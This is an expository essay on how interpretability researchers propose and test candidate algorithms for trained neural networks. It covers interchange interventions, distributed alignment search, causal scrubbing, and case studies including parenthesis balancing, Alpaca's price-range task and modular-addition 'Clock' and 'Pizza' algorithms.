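# Where candidate algorithms come from when interpreting a trained network

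## What a candidate algorithm is and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in terms of a procedure that a person could follow. Developers don't write this procedure themselves. They design the training process, which produces a large file of numbers that does the task. To find out how the network does the task, a researcher has to propose a specific step-by-step procedure, called a *candidate algorithm*, and check it against the network's internals. Researchers now have fairly rigorous ways to check candidates but not to come up with them, and a check can only test an algorithm that someone has proposed.

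### Inside the network

The numbers in the file are the *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. The network multiplies and adds using the weights and an input to produce intermediate numbers, the *activations*, which differ from one input to the next. Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Every layer updates these vectors with two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's, for instance from the first number of a sum to the equals sign. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favor for its small size, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token.

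Researchers can read every one of these numbers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that in one sense a full causal explanation of any network therefore already exists, but human readers can't make sense of it. Researchers look for the algorithm at a level that the neuroscientist David Marr described, above the raw numbers and below the record of inputs and outputs.

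That record is easy to read, but it doesn't settle which algorithm is running. A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a. The total is the same either way, so no number of test sums can distinguish the two. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the logical formula "(p and q) or r", which always has the same truth value as "(p or r) and (q or r)". The training data held only inputs and correct answers, so either formula would have fit it. Longer tasks allow more algorithms. For the task of checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six different programs. Four sort the list first, and two use the fact that a list of ten with no duplicates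 must be complete. Strictly speaking, the number of possible algorithms is infinite, because anyone can pad an algorithm with useless steps, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in a footnote to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

### The candidate as a causal model

Procedures that give the same answer to every ordinary sum can still give different answers if someone changes an intermediate value, and the standard test relies on this. The researcher first writes the candidate as a *causal model*, a graph of variables, each computed from its parents, in which one can overwrite any variable and follow the effect. The model for the first way of adding has an intermediate variable P = a + b and outputs P + c. The model for the rival has P = b + c and outputs a + P. Given the inputs (1, 2, 4), both models output 7. If the researcher then overwrites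 P with 20, the first model outputs 24 and the second outputs 21.

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables, so a researcher can intervene on it in the same way. The researcher still needs a link between the candidate's few variables and the network's many thousands. An *alignment map* provides this link by assigning each variable of the candidate to some part of the activations and translating the values there into values of the variable. The researcher also needs a way to overwrite P inside the network without knowing which pattern of activations stands for 20.

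The *interchange intervention* gets around this by borrowing a pattern from a second run. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations at the place where P should be. Then the researcher runs the network on a base input, pastes the recorded activations in at that place, and lets the rest of the computation carry on. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 4), with total 7, and the source input is (5, 3, 1), with total 9. The output after the swap depends on what the swapped activations hold:

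| Content of the swapped activations | Sum after the swap | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | (5 + 3) + 4 | 12 |
| b + c | 1 + (3 + 1) | 5 |
| a + c | (5 + 1) + 2 | 8 |
| b alone | 1 + 3 + 4 | 8 |
| the whole total | 5 + 3 + 1 | 9 |
| nothing that affects the answer | 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 |

An output of 12 is evidence for a + b, and an output of 5 is evidence for b + c. An output of 8 would be ambiguous, because this pair of inputs can't distinguish a + c from b alone. A different source, such as (5, 9, 1), can distinguish them, because the predicted output is then 8 for a + c and 14 for b alone. Researchers run the swap on many pairs to resolve such ambiguities.

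*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) opens with a three-number adder of this kind and contrasts the swap with an older tool, the probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity out of the activations. It can succeed on information that the network never uses. The swap doesn't have this weakness, because replacing unused activations leaves the answer at 7.

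*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the network's output is what the candidate predicts. It can be below 100% even when the network makes no mistakes on its task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs and gets all four cases right. The candidate has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the candidate's prediction after six of them, so the IIA is 81.25%.

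If interventions on matching parts always have matching effects, the candidate is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that alignment map. In symbols, with N for the network, A for the algorithm, x for an input and i for an intervention on the network:

$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The claim always depends on the map, so a low score might mean that the candidate is wrong, or only that the researcher looked for its variables in the wrong place.

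### Finding a variable in the activations

Early work looked for each variable in a group of neurons (single entries of an activation vector), trying one group after another. But networks often spread a quantity across many neurons, each of which helps to represent several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another "and" network, whose weights rotate its two inputs by 20 degrees before adding them. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If the first neuron held the first input, swapping it should give "true", but the output is about −0.26, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. The first input is instead encoded at an angle to the neurons. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees, swapping the first of the new coordinates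 and then undoing the rotation gives an output of 0.08, which is "true" as predicted.

A person can spot the right angle with two neurons but not with 768, so *distributed alignment search* learns it instead. The method keeps the network and the candidate fixed and adjusts only a rotation of the activations, using gradient descent, the same process of gradual numerical correction that trains networks. The adjustments bring the network's output after a swap closer to the candidate's output after the corresponding swap. The result is a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that plays the role of the variable better than any other the search found.

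A learned rotation can do much better than a neuron-by-neuron search. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural candidate first checks each pair and then compares the two results. Its IIA reached 1.00 with a learned rotation, against 0.60 for the best groups of neurons that a brute-force search could find. A competing candidate whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed near chance (0.5), so the rotation was not simply fitting whatever algorithm the researchers gave it. But when the same team ran the search on networks with random weights, which couldn't do the task, IIA rose above chance once the hidden layers were far larger than the input. The restriction to rotations is also important, because a proof shows that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm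 to any network. The method is still in regular use, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies a learned subspace of this sort to Meta's language model Llama.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then measured the IIA of several candidates at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, "first plus second" (a + b) scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so at the second number it has access to the first but not yet to the third. However, no partial sum got a perfect score in those middle layers. The only candidate with a perfect IIA in every layer was the one whose single intermediate variable is the whole total. That candidate doesn't specify the order of addition, and a candidate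 that specifies so little can easily get a perfect IIA.

Middling scores are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a candidate is mostly right if 70% of the swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. A case from Li and colleagues gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In their network for "(p and q) or r", a place in layer 7 scored about 0.78 as the holder of the final answer. They then sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked. One large group consisted mostly of inputs where "p and q" is false, and on those inputs the final answer is just r. A place that carries only r could therefore score fairly high as the holder of the final answer.

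### Two orders of work

There are two ways to arrive at a candidate and a map, and they put the human guess in different places.

*Algorithm-first* work proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this "what-then-where"; Sun and Toneva call it top-down. Here the guess comes at the very beginning, and it is a guess about the whole procedure. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, show what depends on it. They studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price falls between two bounds, and they thought of four candidates:

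- one checks the price against the lower bound as a separate step;
- one checks it against each bound and combines the two verdicts;
- one measures the distance from the midpoint of the range;
- one treats the range as a single item and compares the price with that.

All four algorithms solve the task perfectly in principle. The two that check the bounds separately reached an IIA of at least 0.85, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. The other two peaked at about 0.72, compared with around 0.60 for a random rotation. The result is clear, but it only ranks the four algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested. If they had thought only of the midpoint and the range, their best score would have been about 0.72, and they could not have told from it that they should try separate checks on the bounds. They might equally have blamed the search algorithm, since they acknowledge that it can easily be the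 reason a search fails to find an alignment.

*Circuit-first* work (where-then-what, or bottom-up) starts from the network. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour by itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps. The researcher picks a task and a set of inputs, treats the network as a graph whose nodes are typically attention heads and MLP layers, and swaps activations at one node at a time to see which nodes affect the answer. Those nodes make up the circuit. Software can now do much of this search. The researcher can score the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's.

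At that point the researcher knows how the components connect but still has to work out what each one does. Sharkey and colleagues write that "researchers rely on their intuition" for this step, which automated circuit discovery does not cover. Researchers guess a component's function, design an experiment to test the guess, and revise it. Each guess is narrower than in algorithm-first work, because it concerns one attention head at a time and the circuit has already ruled out most of the network. Papers tend to present only the final description, so readers seldom learn which other candidates the researchers considered and dropped.

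Méloux and colleagues write that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test, and that earlier work, such as the Alpaca study, proposed a few by hand. A year later, Sun and Toneva still described how candidates are proposed as "highly ad hoc", and added that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible one.

Researchers have drawn candidates from a fairly small number of sources. Many write a program by hand and repair it when it fails. Some take a known identity or construction from mathematics, or a textbook procedure from computer science. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues recommended drawing on linguistics and cognitive science, which had decades of explicit models of language and reasoning. Some researchers write candidates in a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, which rules out procedures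 that a transformer couldn't run. Others try to extract the program directly from the weights. More recently, researchers have used language models, or causal models learned from data, to propose candidates. The number of candidates a source can supply matters, as well as their quality. Méloux and colleagues found that even very small networks can match several incompatible algorithms with perfect IIA, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems when only one candidate has been tested.

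## Writing a program by hand and repairing it

The most direct way to get a candidate algorithm is to write the program one would write for the task anyway. This program often fits the network only in part, and the researcher then has to work out what to change.

### A network that checks parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if all of them pair up, each opening one with a later closing one, as in "(())()". *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to test candidate algorithms and tries it on a small transformer that labels strings as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. It correctly labels 99.99% of randomly generated strings of up to 40 parentheses.

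Most programmers would solve this task with a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one at each opening parenthesis and goes down by one at each closing one. The string is balanced if the counter ends at zero (there are as many opening as closing parentheses) and never drops below zero on the way (nothing closes before it opens). The Redwood team called this a natural algorithm and noted that OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3 models wrote something similar when prompted.

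The team then changed the algorithm to match what they saw inside the network. One change was to scan from right to left. The network seems to work in this direction, probably because it gives its answer at a marker in front of the first parenthesis. The counter then has to go up at ")" and down at "(".

A bigger change is that the network doesn't seem to keep a counter at all. An attention head takes a weighted average over positions, with weights that add up to one, so a proportion is easier for it to compute than a count. At each position i, one head in the first layer gives roughly equal weight to that position and all later ones. It writes a vector h_open for each "(" and a nearly opposite vector h_close for each ")". If p_i is the share of opening parentheses from position i to the end, the head's output is approximately

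$$(2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{open} - h_{close}}{2}$$

The first test then becomes p_1 = 1/2, and the second becomes p_i ≤ 1/2 at every position. Here are both versions for a balanced string and for an unbalanced one that differs only in its last two symbols:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Counter, from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
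| Share of "(" from here on | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unbalanced string | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Counter, from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of "(" from here on | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The unbalanced string passes the equal-numbers test and fails only at position 6, where the counter is negative and the share is above one half.

The team also added a check that the string starts with "(". This check is redundant, because a string that starts with ")" always fails one of the other two tests. The evidence for it came from measuring how far individual heads pushed the final answer on many strings. Two heads pushed toward "unbalanced" on strings that begin with ")" but have equal numbers of "(" and ")", which they would not do if they carried only the result of the equal-numbers test. A third head appeared to carry the result of the height test, which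 checks that the counter never goes negative.

### Causal scrubbing

To test this account, Redwood Research turned it into a list of swaps that ought to do no harm. If a head carries only the result of the equal-numbers test, then its activations on one string that passes should be as good as its activations on any other string that passes. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at the same time:

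1. Draw a reference string at random and note its correct label. The network itself never runs on this string.
2. For each head that carries a test result, draw a random string that has the same result on that test as the reference, and use the head's activations from that string. Each head gets its own string.
3. For all the parts that don't matter according to the hypothesis, use activations from yet another random string, which doesn't have to agree with the reference on anything.
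4. If the hypothesis also specifies where a head gets its information, repeat steps 2 and 3 for the parts that feed into the head, and continue back to the input.
5. Compute the network's answer from this patchwork and compare it with the reference string's label. Average over many reference strings.

To test the most detailed hypothesis for the parentheses network, the researcher mixes activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. An interchange intervention is usually meant to change the answer in a way that the candidate algorithm predicts. In this test, the answer should stay the same if the hypothesis is right, so the researcher only has to check whether the network still does its task.

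The team measured this with the *loss*, a penalty that is close to zero when the network gives a high probability to the right label and becomes very large when it is confident of the wrong one. They put the results on a scale where the intact network scores 100% and a network with randomly shuffled answers scores 0%:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
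| Two heads test for equal numbers, one tests the height | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| With the check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| With that check, and the source of the two heads' information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| With that check, and a separate height test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| With that check, and a height test that uses an adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
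| With that check, the source, and the adjusted height test | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The *adjusted share* is another repair that came from looking at the network. The first-layer head gives most of its weight to the current and later positions, but some goes to earlier ones. The team replaced p_i with a mixture of b times the share of "(" before position i and (1 − b) times the share from i onward, and estimated b from the head's attention weights. The new program still labels every string correctly, because in a string with equal numbers of both symbols, the shares before and after a point can't both be above one half, and b is small enough that the mixture is above one half exactly when p_i is. A string with unequal numbers fails the other test anyway. The change made the program less natural but raised its score from 77% to 84%.

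The scores are less helpful for finding such repairs. Adding the check on the first symbol raised the score from 88% to 93%, but the team wrote that the 88% alone wouldn't have made it clear that anything was missing. The score can also be high when an important part is absent. In one control, they gave the two equal-numbers heads the first-layer head's output for a random string, which should have removed the information about proportions, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

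In another experiment, the score rose from 77% to 84% for what the team considered a bad reason. They had made the hypothesis with a separate height test at each position more specific by splitting the activations at each position into several terms and drawing each term from a different string. Added detail should normally lower the score. But the network can call a string unbalanced because of stray evidence at a single position, and mixing terms from different strings diluted that evidence. The team proposes letting an adversary require the terms to be drawn from the same string wherever the hypothesis allows it, which would bring the score back to 77%.

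The same team also repaired a hand-written account of *induction*, the tendency of a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text to predict B after the next A. In the simple account, one head records the token before each position, and a later head finds a position whose previous token matches the current one. This account scored 35% in a two-layer language model. The team then let the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let it use more of what the first layer computes about the current token, and treated three first-layer heads as a special case. These changes raised the score to 86%. Because the simple account was popular, its low score is a fairly strong reason to be cautious about hand-written programs that nobody has tested in this way.

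### Doubts about the score

A constant guess would have beaten the fullest hypothesis for the parentheses network. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so someone who never looks at the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22. On the team's scale, the constant guess would score about 87%, higher than the 72% for the fullest hypothesis and both versions that test the height position by position. The team acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. The network is extremely confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they expected that rescaling its confidence would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since the scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always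 answering "unbalanced". Still, I think most readers would take "72% of the loss recovered" to mean a much better result than this.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret such scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, he called negative results the core contribution of the work and said they had led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. A reply to the review was more positive, reporting that explanations of small networks for modular addition had held up quite well under the same kind of test.

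A high score isn't conclusive either. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a follow-up that Redwood supported, gives examples of wrong hypotheses that pass because the swaps make the network better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. It adds that the method can't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same output on every input. A commenter on the paper objected that this depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. If a researcher writes quicksort as several separate steps and the network runs merge sort, the swaps for those steps should damage the network's performance. The objection seems right, but it helps only if the researcher has written out the steps.

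### Four programs for one instruction

The Redwood team refined one program. Wu and colleagues wrote four at the outset for Alpaca's price task and compared them. The instruction was to say yes only if an item costs between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. The two bounds were always between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ranges. Within these limits it was right 85% of the time. The four programs differ in what they compute on the way to the answer:

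| Intermediate variable | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range as a single item | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The midpoint program answers yes if the distance from the price to the midpoint is at most half the width of the range.

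A swap can distinguish these programs even when both inputs have the same answer. Suppose the base input has a range of 2 to 6 dollars and a price of 4, and the source has a range of 5 to 9 and a price of 7, so both answers are yes. Swapping the result of the lower-bound check changes nothing, because the price is above the lower bound in both cases. Swapping in the source's midpoint, 7, should change the answer to no, because the base price of 4 is 3 dollars away from it and half the base range's width is only 2. Swapping the whole range should also give no, since 4 isn't between 5 and 9.

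Wu and colleagues searched for each variable with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions the variable takes up. They searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched the token just before the price, where no comparison could have happened yet. They ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

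The two programs that check bounds scored 0.36 to 0.40 above a random rotation, and the other two only 0.10 to 0.12. The results of the bound checks were easiest to find around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token of the prompt. An alignment that the search learned on the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on 2.51 to 5.51. Alignments also held when irrelevant text was added before the instruction and when "True" and "False" replaced "yes" and "no", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases. These checks are important because a search on a network with random weights reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about as high as the midpoint program in Alpaca, but that alignment fell to zero on all of them.

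Alpaca very probably compares the price with each bound separately. It is less clear how strongly this counts against the other two programs, because the search started at the price and could have missed a variable for the whole range at the earlier tokens, where the bounds appear. The two successful programs aren't really alternatives, because the first is the second with one variable left out. None of the four programs explains why Alpaca gets 15% of inputs wrong. On those inputs, the program with both checks still had an IIA of 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca runs the same checks there and goes wrong at some other step.

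### Combining programs that each fit in part

Sometimes none of the hand-written programs fits well. In the network that Pîslar and colleagues trained to add three numbers, no partial sum had a perfect IIA in the middle layers. They suspected that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they repaired the program by using a different one for each group of inputs. For instance, a combined program might start by adding the first two numbers if the first is at most 3, start with the last two if the first is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once.

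To find the groups, the researchers run the swap in both directions on every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs and record whether it succeeds both times, once or never. For each program, they build a group by adding inputs, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its program and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assign any inputs that no program can cover to a trivial program whose only variable is the total.

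Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs with a non-trivial program the *strength* of a hypothesis, and its IIA the *faithfulness*. There is a trade-off between the two, since assigning every input to the trivial program gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations were stronger than any of their members alone when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

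They repeated this with a network that evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". They considered two programs. One evaluates the part in parentheses and then applies the outer "not". The other uses De Morgan's laws to move the "not" inward, which turns the example into "X or not Y". When they required a perfect IIA in layer 10, individual variables covered at most half of the 64 inputs. One combination covered 75%, and another, which included a variable from the De Morgan program, covered 88%.

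These are large gains in coverage, but a list of the inputs a program covers doesn't show why it covers them. The combined program also contains only variables the researchers had already written down.

### Finding the missing variable

Li and colleagues use the same kind of pairwise swaps to find out what the original program left out. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right, so that the network's own mistakes don't count against the explanation.
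2. Find the best place in the network for one of the candidate's variables. If the IIA there is well above chance but far from perfect, continue.
3. Run swaps in both directions between pairs of inputs, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs succeed both ways.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary between the groups is probably real, and the features that the classifier relies on help to identify it.

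The Redwood team had done something similar informally. They swapped one position at a time, checked which strings then had a high loss, and found that the marker at the end of a string carries information about the last parenthesis.

Li and colleagues' main demonstration uses the GPT-2 network for "(p and q) or r". Each input is a row of six tokens. p is true when the third and fifth tokens differ, q when the first and sixth differ, and r when the second and fourth are the same. The researchers' first candidate had only the final answer, with no intermediate variables. At the place in layer 7 where that answer had a middling IIA, the inputs fell into two groups. Swaps mostly worked within each group and mostly failed between them. Since "p and q" was always false in one group and always true in the other, the candidate needed it as a separate variable.

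They then ran the recipe on "p and q", which aligned almost perfectly at one place in layer 7 and less well at one in layer 5. When they split the inputs by how well swaps worked at the layer 5 place, p was false for every input in one group, so p had to be a variable too. After two rounds they had the whole program, which combines p and q and then combines the result with r.

Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses this formula and not its equivalent, "(p or r) and (q or r)". The nearly perfect alignment for "p and q" is good evidence, because the equivalent formula never computes "p and q". But they report alignments only for variables of the first formula. Searching for "p or r" as well would have made the comparison more direct.

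The researchers describe the recovery as "from scratch", which is true in that the candidate began with only the output. However, they had built the task from p, q and r, and they used the truth values of these statements to describe the groups. Someone who didn't know the formula would have had two groups of token sequences and would have had to notice what distinguished them. The classifier also worked with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. With these features, predicting the groups doesn't require hand-made labels, but a person still has to say what the features mean.

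Results on larger models are more modest. Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled the cup. The candidate algorithm finds the right statement by its position in the list. The recipe separated questions about statements near the beginning or end of the list, where the candidate worked, from questions about the middle, where it mostly didn't. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by hand. The recipe found it automatically but didn't supply a program for the middle of the list.

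Another test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and the variable was the language people speak in a given city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but the recipe found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98% within each language. This high IIA is weak evidence for the candidate, because when both cities are English-speaking, almost any candidate would predict "English" after the swap, even one where the swapped activations have nothing to do with language. The failure of swaps between languages is more informative, because it indicates that the aligned activations don't hold the language in general.

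### The researcher's idea of a natural solution

In the parentheses network and in Alpaca, the program a person would naturally write was a good starting point. The parentheses network seems to apply the two tests that a programmer would use, and the repairs mostly concern how the network represents the quantities in those tests. Alpaca seems to check a price against two bounds, as most people would. But researchers tend to choose tasks for which they already know a simple program. The Redwood team said they did this deliberately, to make the network's computation easier to reason about. These successes are therefore weak evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a short program, which include most of what language models do.

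The researcher also has to think of the right program, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls a clear limitation of causal abstraction. Li and colleagues concede something similar about their recipe, which they describe as a structured search for programs within a task that someone has already defined.

Repair makes the first guess less critical if the researcher looks at more than the score. The change from a counter to proportions came from examining the attention weights, and "p and q" came from comparing inputs where swaps worked with inputs where they failed. The redundant check for an opening parenthesis is perhaps the best example, because a programmer would have no reason to include it and the version without it already scored 88%.

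## Candidates from mathematics: rival accounts of networks that add

The program a person would write was little help in interpreting one family of small networks. These networks do *modular addition*, in which sums start over at a fixed number n, as hours do on a clock. With n = 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract n if the total is n or more. But the networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 7 comes after 6, and have to learn the order from examples. Since 2023, researchers have used trigonometry, plane geometry, numerical integration and number theory to explain what these networks learn, and have disagreed about whether the explanations describe different algorithms.

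### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with n = 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on most others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Memory alone can't explain correct answers on unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some procedure.

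The clue was that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs went from 0 to 112. The standard tool for waves is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of sines and cosines of different frequencies. Most lists need many frequencies, but the network's embedding, the table that holds a vector for each input number, needed only six of the 56 possible ones. Later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

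A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency f, the embedding therefore places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n. Going all the way around leads back to the start, just as in modular addition, so the network can add two numbers by adding their angles. Writing w for 2πf/n, the school formulas for this are:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
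$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The candidate algorithm, which later researchers named the *Clock*, has four steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb at each of the five frequencies.
2. Combine them with the formulas above to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
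4. Add up the scores from all five frequencies.

The last step matters because a single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With n = 113 and f = 1, the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998. Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues compared the Clock's formula with the network's *logits*, the scores it gives to the possible answers. The formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. When they replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss went down. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

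This is good evidence for the circles and the form of the scores, but weaker evidence for step 2. Nanda and colleagues could read off waves in a + b from the MLP layer's output, but they didn't explain how the layer produced them from its input.

### Averaging two points

The formulas in step 2 multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can help with this because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer for n = 59 with attention that always gave both numbers the same weight, so the attention could only add their embeddings. The network still arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task.

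Zhong and colleagues found their candidate in plane geometry. On a clock face, the midpoint between 4 and 6 lies in the direction of 5, and the midpoint between 10 and 12 lies in the opposite direction, towards 11. Both pairs add up to 10 on the clock, and doubling either direction also gives 10 (11 doubled is 22, which is 10 on the clock). In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This is why the algorithm is called *Pizza*.

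In symbols, the average of the two points is

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right)\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right)\right]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the midpoint, and the factor in front gives its distance from the centre. The network then has to double the angle, which requires an absolute value but no multiplication of the inputs. An MLP layer can do this easily, because its neurons apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The distance from the centre stays in the result, so the two algorithms have different logits:

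$$\text{Clock: } \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right)\right|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

With n = 59 and f = 1, the logits for the correct answer are:

| a − b | 0 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

When the numbers are 29 apart, they lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The correct answer still has the highest score, but its lead over the next answer is about 0.00015, compared with 0.006 for the Clock.

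Interchange intervention accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference. If a researcher replaces the attention layer's entire output with activations from another pair, the network should output that pair's sum under either algorithm. The researcher has to look at the size of the logits as well as the answer. Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that do this. *Distance irrelevance* is close to 0 if the correct logit depends only on a − b, and close to 1 if a − b hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in either embedding. The Pizza treats both embeddings alike, whereas the effect of changing one in the Clock depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary transformer.

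They also restricted the embedding to one circle at a time. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula only 75%. Accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected if the midpoint was too close to the centre. One circle gave 33% accuracy overall and three gave 91%, so each circle seems to work at some values of a − b where others fail. The ordinary transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

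Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did something more complicated that didn't involve circles. These findings cast some doubt on the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. If even modular addition has several solutions, explaining one network might not help much in understanding the next.

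### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had tried every input and confirmed that the MLP layer doubles the angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how it does so, again in networks with fixed attention and n = 59. Each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has its own offset φ, the angle at which it responds most strongly. The weights from the neuron to the answers have an offset of almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

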